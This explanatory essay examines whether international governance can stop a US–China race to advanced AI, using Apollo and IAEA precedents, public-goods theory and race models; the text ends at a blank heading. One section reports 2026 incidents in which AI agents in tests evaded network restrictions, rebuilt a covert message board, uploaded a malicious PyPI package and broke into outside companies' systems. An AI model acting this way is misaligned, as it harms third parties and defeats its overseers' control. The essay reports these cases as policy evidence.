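# Can international governance of advanced AI prevent a race between states? The Apollo and IAEA precedents

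## The question and the terms it needs

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means the treaties, institutions, technical standards and informal understandings through which states try to steer a technology that crosses their borders. One obstacle to governing the most advanced AI is that many governments and companies believe the first state to build transformative AI will set the rules for everyone else. Transformative AI is AI that would change economies and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. A government that believes this has reason to hurry and to distrust any agreement that might slow it down. Rivals that see it hurrying can come to believe the same thing.

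A race is a contest in which each state speeds up, or takes more risk, because it fears that another will develop a technology first. Two countries can develop the same technology side by side for decades without racing if neither has this fear, and a country that has it can race against a rival that is hardly moving. Whether international governance can prevent a race depends a good deal on whether the first state to develop the technology really gains the power to write the rules. If it does, a state gives up a great deal by agreeing to wait, but it gives up less if states that arrive later usually get a say.

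### How governments state the claim

The plainest official version is in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which the Trump administration described the United States as racing for global dominance in AI because "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan cites America's victory in the space race as grounds for saying that the country and its allies must win this race too. In a statement at the front of the plan, President Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. The government's web page *AI Action Plan* repeats the line about ecosystems and standards, but it lists "security" benefits instead of military ones and leaves out the space race.

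In September 2026 Trump went further, declaring that whoever wins the AI race will gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears* (Feng and Martínez, 2026) describes him presenting AI development as a critical race against China, despite fears within the industry that AI could destroy humanity. On 22 September he took this position to the United Nations, addressing the governments whose consent an international agreement would need. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, he vowed to encourage AI rather than rein it in.

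Chinese officials use different language. Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan at an international conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan came out. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds the Chinese plan more narrowly concerned with international governance, standards and norms. In the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, asks whether the leading technological powers can compete and cooperate without letting their rivalry turn into domination. The Chinese government presumably wants to help write the international rules, since it built its AI plan around standards and norms.

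The American wording also departs from the popular version of the belief. The White House tied standards to the largest ecosystem, not the earliest invention. It proposed that the United States export its "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance, so that those countries do not turn to its rivals. On this account, the state with the most users sets the rules. A state could build transformative AI first and still fail to set them, for instance by keeping the technology at home, while a state some months behind could succeed. The administration partly conceded this when it wrote that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in some areas of business and research. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott argues that Chinese open models such as DeepSeek-R1 are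 already shaping technical standards and reducing reliance on American technology.

### Three senses of "setting the rules"

In its most modest sense, international governance means writing technical standards. A standard is a shared specification, such as how two systems exchange data or how a tester measures an error rate. Committees draft many standards in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, where a company whose product already fills the market has an advantage because its existing practice is often the easiest to agree on. The White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and directed American officials to use the same bodies to promote innovation and American values. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* treats this little-noticed part of the White House plan as central to relations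 between the two countries.

This kind of influence is valuable but limited, because other states can amend a standard, ignore it or write a competing one. It does not always require a technical lead. The European Union is home to none of the two or three strongest model builders, yet its AI Act came into force in August 2024. Scott reads the EU's approach as an attempt to repeat the success of its data protection law, the GDPR, by setting a global benchmark, but he doubts that such strict requirements can keep pace with the technology.

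Dictating terms to other states goes much further, because one government tells others what they may do and penalizes them if they refuse. The United States already does this in a mild form by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China and pressing its allies to do the same. The White House proposed that if allies fill the gap with their own sales, Washington should respond with secondary tariffs or with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make using American technology.

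The extreme form would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Whether AI could ever give anyone such a lead is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

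The last sense is shaping the future irreversibly. A state in control of vastly superior AI might fix arrangements that nobody could later undo, such as who governs, which countries stay independent and what the AI systems work towards. To do this, it would have to keep its lead long enough to entrench it. Scott suspects that the advantage of moving first in AI may be short-lived because development is continuous. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper that advises the United States to spend money on keeping its options open, because so much about the next phase is unknown. A government that rushed out a system it could not control might also settle the future for everyone, including itself, without intending to.

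Evidence for one of these senses is weak evidence for the others. American success in a standards committee is very weak evidence that Washington could coerce Beijing, and successful coercion may have no lasting effect. Yet the senses are easy to conflate, as the White House did when it moved from standards to military benefits within a single sentence.

### The technology and the means of controlling it

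A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as better ones appear. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its ability, so it need not be superintelligent. AI that did ordinary office and laboratory work cheaply enough, and in large enough quantities, might transform an economy without outthinking the best scientists.

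Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sits between them, and many people use the term for the finishing line of the race. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues did not impose a definition on their contributors, most of whom mean a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. The contributors do not share a definition of the race either. Several describe a competition to reach some unspecified weapon that AGI would make possible, and the editors point to a separate article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five different races between the United States and China alone. A government that cannot define the finishing line will have trouble knowing whether a rival has crossed it.

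Recent American official usage has added to the confusion. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). For now, "super intelligence", or SI, means whatever US law already defines as AI, though the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. But the phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. An American document from late 2026 that mentions super intelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. Researchers still use the single word "superintelligence"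 in its older sense, and the difference matters in any negotiation over limits on it.

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Governments are interested in it because chips are physical objects. Officials can count them, license their sale and stop them at a border, which they cannot easily do with an idea or a file. The White House described advanced compute as essential to economic dynamism and new military capabilities, and concluded that America should deny it to adversaries. Its proposals included using location features on the chips to confirm that none were in a country of concern.

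Verification is how parties to a treaty check that the others are keeping it. It requires each party to let the others inspect its activities, whereas a supplier can track its own exports without anyone's agreement. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements on AI are especially hard to verify because its civilian and military uses are deeply entangled and often identical in function, so inspectors would have to see into a state's economic and military secrets to learn anything useful.

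Enforcement means punishing a party found to have broken an agreement. It may involve sanctions, loss of access to a technology or, at the extreme, military force. Good verification does not guarantee enforcement. Even when inspectors document a breach thoroughly, governments may decide that the drawbacks of punishing the offender are too great.

### Who is in the contest at the end of 2026

Companies, rather than the American and Chinese governments, build the leading AI models. The strongest publicly available models come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot follow some months behind. Stanciuc noted that a document Trump posted to celebrate the new name for AI carried the signatures of leaders from those three American firms and from Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’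 China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks both voiced concern that China was eroding the American lead. The two governments talk to each other about AI, and they influence the race largely through law, money and the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The White House wrote that America and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many critical parts of the process. This gives Washington leverage and Beijing a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

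### Two analogies and a test

Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in 1969, stands for a national project run as a race against a rival. The Action Plan's appeal to the space race rests on Apollo, and implies that America, having won that race, could win another in a different field.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) serves here as the example of an international body that inspects a dangerous technology. States founded it in 1957, and its inspections are meant to detect whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023.

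Neither analogy fits closely. The space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, whereas Scott sees no definite endpoint in AI at which anyone could declare a winner. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, gives two common objections to the nuclear comparison: states controlled the risky technology in the 1950s while industry drives AI today, and no event has demonstrated the dangers of AI as Hiroshima and Nagasaki demonstrated those of the bomb. She still thinks history can show how governments came to agree on rules under uncertainty, though it cannot supply a blueprint.

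To use the precedents in that way, one has to ask the same questions about each: who was ahead and in what, when states wrote the rules, who accepted them, and who checked compliance.

The most direct way to test the belief that the first state to acquire a technology sets its rules is to check when the rules were written. If the belief is correct, they should date from the period when that state alone held the technology, and they should resemble what it wanted. Rules that predate the technology or follow the loss of the monopoly count against the belief. However, Röhrlich argues that building a system of regulation is partly a way of claiming leadership in a field, so a state may look like the leader because it wrote the rules.

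Acceptance matters because a rule that other states reject binds only the state that wrote it. Röhrlich observes that the instruments of the nuclear order were those that states were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones available. A government may sign because it fears the leading state, shares that state's fear of the technology, or gets something in return. Only the first reason looks like the leading state dictating terms. One version of the third is what diplomats call benefit sharing, in which states receive access to a technology and accept limits on how they use it.

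A governance scheme may leave compliance unchecked, rely on rival states to watch each other with their own satellites and spies, or give international inspectors a right of entry. It also matters which states the inspectors may visit, because a leading state can write rules for everyone and keep inspectors out of its own facilities.

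## Why many argue that one state cannot govern advanced AI alone

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory without asking any other government, but many argue that this is not enough because AI's harms cross borders, models are easy to copy, and strict rules in one country can push development into another. The Trump administration wants to leave regulation to national governments. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes him and objects that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that somebody abroad had started with AI's help.

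### How harms and developers cross borders

Someone who uses AI for a cyberattack can reach targets in any country with an internet connection. An engineered disease would travel with the people it infected, and an AI system that its operators could no longer stop might spread to servers anywhere. In each case, the country that suffers may have had no say over the system that caused the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability, argues that even well-governed states remain exposed because they share data flows, infrastructure and supply chains with other countries.

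Advanced AI is also hard for one state to control because trained models are easy to copy. A model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, and copying these files costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Once a company has published the weights, or a spy has stolen them, no government can recall them. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it, so a country that could not build a frontier model might still run one.

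The claim that strict rules in one country push AI development to others comes from environmental economics. When some countries make their industries cut pollution, costs there rise and polluting production shifts to countries with laxer rules. The economist Scott Barrett calls this trade leakage in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). It is uncertain how strong the effect would be in AI. A frontier developer cannot easily move its data centres, and many of its staff would refuse to relocate. But its investors can put future money into other countries, and foreign rivals can take its customers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, adds that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

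### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

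OpenAI had a warning before its AI agents breached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an outage in early July led the company to discover that the agents had compromised an internal software repository and were exchanging messages on a board they had created. OpenAI cleared the board, patched the flaw and resumed training. Two days later the agents rebuilt the board by a different method, then used the repository's internet connection to look for outside systems that might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI learned that its own test was behind the Hugging Face breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. According to OpenAI (2026), the pre-release model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. A law covering only released models would therefore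 not have applied to it.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described Claude models entering the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. In all four, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

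In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

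Anthropic at first described the four incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company found that the models had not tried to conceal anything or pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise, and it believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents.

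The Hugging Face breach is indirect evidence about national borders, since both companies have their headquarters in the United States. The PyPI upload is more direct evidence, because programmers all over the world install software from that repository. The most clearly international case involves the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. An American company had built the model and a British agency was running it, so neither government had full authority over both the company and the agency.

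On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published a brief on the OpenAI case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across national borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. According to the brief's summary page, no single country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and the summary page notes that the brief gives no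 estimate of the probability.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute this reading. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because the company gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left its norms weak or unenforced. They call this corporate misbehaviour and think ordinary liability is already sufficient grounds for acting on it. Anthropic's admission that isolation would have prevented its incidents partly supports them. But even if the company is to blame, the harm still crosses borders. A foreign victim may have to sue in the developer's country under that country's law, and according to the panel's brief, some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. Liability also compensates victims only after the damage is done, which would be of little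 use in a pandemic.

### Which parts need everyone, a few states or only one

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Everyone then has an incentive to let somebody else pay. A state can fund such goods by taxing its people, but there is no world government to tax states. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorted global public goods by whose effort they depend on. His categories help separate the parts of AI governance that need wide agreement from those that do not.

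A weakest-link good depends on whichever state does least. Eradicating polio is the standard example, since the disease can return from any country where it survives. Barrett also classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone. He expected states to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, such as by stockpiling vaccines. Keeping AI assistance from people who want to make such a pathogen is also a weakest-link problem, since one capable model without safeguards, available for anyone to download, could undo every other developer's precautions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) extends the reasoning to misaligned AI agents and calls for international rules that leave them "no safe havens". These parts of the problem require almost every state to cooperate, though for now few could train a dangerous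 model, and most would only have to prevent people from running a copied one.

An aggregate-effort good, such as slowing climate change, depends on the total of all contributions, and no single contribution is decisive. *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas for their co-operation to matter much. The overall risk from many AI developers similarly depends on what they all do together.

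Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If one developer reduces its own risk to zero, the total is still about 8.6%.

| Illustration: what changes | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing: ten developers at 1% each | 9.6% |
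| One developer reduces its risk to zero | 8.6% |
| The same, but its work moves to the other nine, raising each one's risk by a ninth | 9.6% |
| One state hosts six of the ten and reduces all six to zero | 3.9% |
| All ten adopt a safety method that halves their risk | 4.9% |

The third row shows leakage, which cancels the whole benefit in this example. The fourth shows how much one state can achieve if it hosts most of the developers. Treating the developers' failures as independent is generous, because companies train their models in similar ways and may share the same flaws. At the extreme, if all ten would fail together or not at all, the total risk would be only 1%, but one developer's caution would not reduce it.

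The last row depends on what Barrett calls a single best effort, where one state's work is enough to supply everybody. An American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. A state will fund such work alone if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. Otherwise several states have to share the cost, as Europeans did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. AI safety research is the obvious candidate for this kind of effort. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that it may be underfunded by default and proposes a joint international project. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists from several countries argue that some safety advances give so little competitive edge that rivals can share them, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. One state could supply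 a good method of testing models, but it could not make foreign developers use it, particularly if it slowed them down.

Mutual restraint means that states agree not to do something, such as build a certain kind of system. Each state may prefer that all stop rather than none, but prefer most of all to continue while the others stop. An agreement then needs a punishment that is severe enough to deter cheating but does not harm the other states so much that they would be unwilling to impose it. Barrett, writing for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, gives the example of an agreement between the United States and Canada to clean up the Great Lakes, which each can enforce by threatening to pollute again if the other does. As the number of parties grows, withdrawing co-operation to punish one cheat hurts more of the countries that complied, so the threat becomes less credible.

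Critics of global agreements point out that the United States and China host nearly all frontier developers. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) puts two countries' share of the compute behind the leading AI systems at roughly 90%. By Barrett's reasoning, this should make restraint easier, because two governments can monitor and credibly threaten each other more easily than 190 can. That is a good reason to begin with Washington and Beijing, but it gives little support to either acting alone. If training became cheap enough for more countries to attempt it, a deal between the two would not last indefinitely unless others joined.

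### The case for national rules first

National governments hold most of the means of controlling AI companies. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI developers before they build systems and before they release them, to hold developers and their executives liable for serious harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A parliament can pass all of these measures without a treaty. The United States also has unusual reach through its controls on chips and models. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described an American export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled them for every customer.

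No international body could have acted that abruptly. Where most of the dangerous work happens in one country, that country's rules may also reduce risk more than a weak treaty among all countries. But the directive could not have shut down a Chinese model, and the threat of exclusion from a market deters only companies that want to sell there. Any treaty that works also depends on national rules, because governments carry out their promises through domestic law. A state that has never inspected its own developers would have little proof of compliance to offer a foreign partner.

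Global bodies are slow, and they can leave bad rules in place for years. When SARS broke out in China, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret without breaking the regulations, and the disease spread round the world within weeks. Barrett notes that a poor standard can persist even when everyone would gain from changing it, as some economists believe has happened with the QWERTY keyboard. A single set of AI rules, written before anyone knows which safeguards work, could leave poor standards in place in the same way. Governments have little evidence so far. UN India's *AI explained* counts more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide, and reports that people rarely test whether they work.

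This is a strong reason to try rules out nationally before fixing them in a treaty, but treaties can also change. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and governments amended it in 1990 to cover poorer countries' compliance costs. It succeeded, but according to Anomaly, it did better than the Kyoto climate treaty partly because industry had cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals. A government that gives up a more powerful AI model has no such substitute.

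Governments must also decide how much to put in an agreement. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover matters on which people's values differ, such as genetic enhancement. The same caution applies to AI, where governments disagree about censorship and surveillance but none gains from an engineered pandemic. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures have backed, likewise argue that even rival states share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders.

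## How competition between states can lower safety

Rival governments may all want to avoid an AI disaster and still take risks that make one more likely. Testing a system and fixing the problems found takes time, so a state that does both may lose the race to one that doesn't. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of this problem. These help to work out when it is rational to skimp on safety, and therefore what an agreement would have to change, though they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

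### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

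Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower must choose safety just below s − D to overtake it. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the follower, the chance that its AI would work, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore choose complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Otherwise it is limited to D/e, because at any higher level the follower would gain by lowering its own safety to overtake.

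| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety when D = 0.2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because it could then use some of its lead to work on safety. His argument holds in the model if enmity stays the same. But if racing increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that China might attack before the United States built superintelligence, and that Washington might not choose to use its lead for safety at all.

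### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens when teams know less about each other and when there are more teams. The table applies their formulas to a case in which enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
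|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everybody's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

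Information about the teams' progress can also lower safety. A team that knows its rival is close knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether a cut would help. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was always the safest condition, though full knowledge could be safer than partial knowledge if both enmity and the importance of skill were low. International inspections might therefore encourage both governments to hurry if inspectors told each how far the other had got, without any agreement to hold either back.

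That conclusion depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a probability of winning that rises with the size of the lead, at a rate set by a parameter called decisiveness. In the paper's formula, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and about 88% when it is 10. When decisiveness is very high, the better score almost always wins and the model behaves like the older one.

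Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less to who wins, because giving up safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing everyone's capabilities was riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness was high. Whether openness is dangerous therefore depends partly on how much luck is involved in building advanced AI, which nobody has measured. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This seems realistic for AI, since a state that comes second may still run an unsafe system.

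### The state that is behind

In the original model, by Armstrong and his co-authors, a small lead is always more dangerous than a large one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, this is true only under some conditions, because a state can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until it has learned how to make it safer. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the original model.

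The result reverses if enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind. The laggard would probably lose if it waited, so it gambles on a technology it does not yet understand. If it caught up, it could compete with less risk, and the shared danger would fall. This effect is absent from the older model, in which capability is fixed and the leading team always wins in the end, so only the leader's precautions affect the outcome.

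Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can backfire. If rivals are holding back their riskiest systems out of fear, making those systems somewhat safer may persuade them to go ahead, which cancels some or all of the benefit. The previous section described safety research as something one state could supply to everyone. This result is a reason to expect less from small safety improvements, though not from a method that removes most of the danger.

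An experiment offers some support for the idea that competitors become more reckless when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and these patterns explained their behaviour better than their general appetite for risk did. The analyses were exploratory, and participants in a laboratory game have much less at stake than governments. Still, the result suggests that export controls meant to keep a rival behind could make it less careful.

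### Two games that look alike

In the models so far, safety is a matter of degree. In much of the debate over treaties, people instead treat it as a choice between racing and holding back, and disagree about which of two standard games the states are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma or coordination game, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

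The table shows one state's payoffs. The stag hunt figures come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), and the prisoner's dilemma figures differ in only one number.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: race | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 12 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, a government that is confident its rival is holding back will do the same, so it only needs assurance, which could come from inspections, satellite pictures or a record of kept promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is holding back doesn't help, because a state with that proof still gains 2 by racing. An agreement would also have to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty larger than 2 for cheating. Inspections would still matter, but only for detecting breaches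 so that they can be punished.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. They start from the assumptions used to justify racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of a technology that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. To win, a state would have to survive all three dangers, so it would prefer to hold back if it knew its rival was holding back too.

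The paper concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. With its payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. But these numbers are illustrative, and they make being left behind only slightly worse than a race, even though the paper treats being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If the payoff for holding back while the rival races were −10 instead of 0, the state would need to be about 58% confident. The game would still be a stag hunt, but cooperation would require considerably better inspections.

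Another example shows why a government that fears disaster might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its own survival would build. It would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building to less than 10%.

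### When each game applies

The same model can produce both games. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first.

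A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is greater than the shared danger, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in a stag hunt. For illustration, if coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 20 (B), and the cautious country has a 25% chance of coming first (x), the extra gain is 20. A shared danger of 15 would then make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and one of 25 would make it a stag hunt. The dispute over which game applies is therefore largely about how much winning is worth and how dangerous hurrying is. Katzke and Futerman reach the more hopeful answer, a stag hunt, because they assume that racing is extremely dangerous.

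When Abraham and colleagues let the game repeat, even countries in a prisoner's dilemma could sometimes cooperate, because each could threaten to accelerate permanently if the other did. This works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat is weaker when AGI is close, because the game ends once somebody builds it and there may be no later round in which to punish a cheat. Root (2026) likewise found, in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

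Another option is a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. It can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but if the rewards of being first are high, whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between the two states.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the most optimistic of the recent models. The harm from losing control, C, can be several times the value of a safe victory, whereas in the 2013 model the worst outcome for a team was no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. A state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe.

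If two states are evenly matched, defeat is total and a small lead is usually enough to win, then according to the model's formulas both states race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses even if the other does not. Doubling the paper's uncertainty setting from 0.1 to 0.2, which makes the outcome less predictable, lowers those thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races.

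The RAND model has no equivalent of the highest range, in which a state stops without any assurance. It assumes that both countries suffer the same harm whether one or both accelerate, so a country gains nothing by being careful alone. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that the danger depends on the winner's own precautions, so a state can reduce the risk by refusing to rush. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a second reckless project adds much danger to the first.

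Their argument that a moratorium is becoming more realistic is weaker than the mathematics. It rests on the claim that governments increasingly fear losing control, and most of the examples, such as the first AI safety summit and the founding of safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration's later talk of dominance is evidence against that claim. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

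### Are the United States and China racing?

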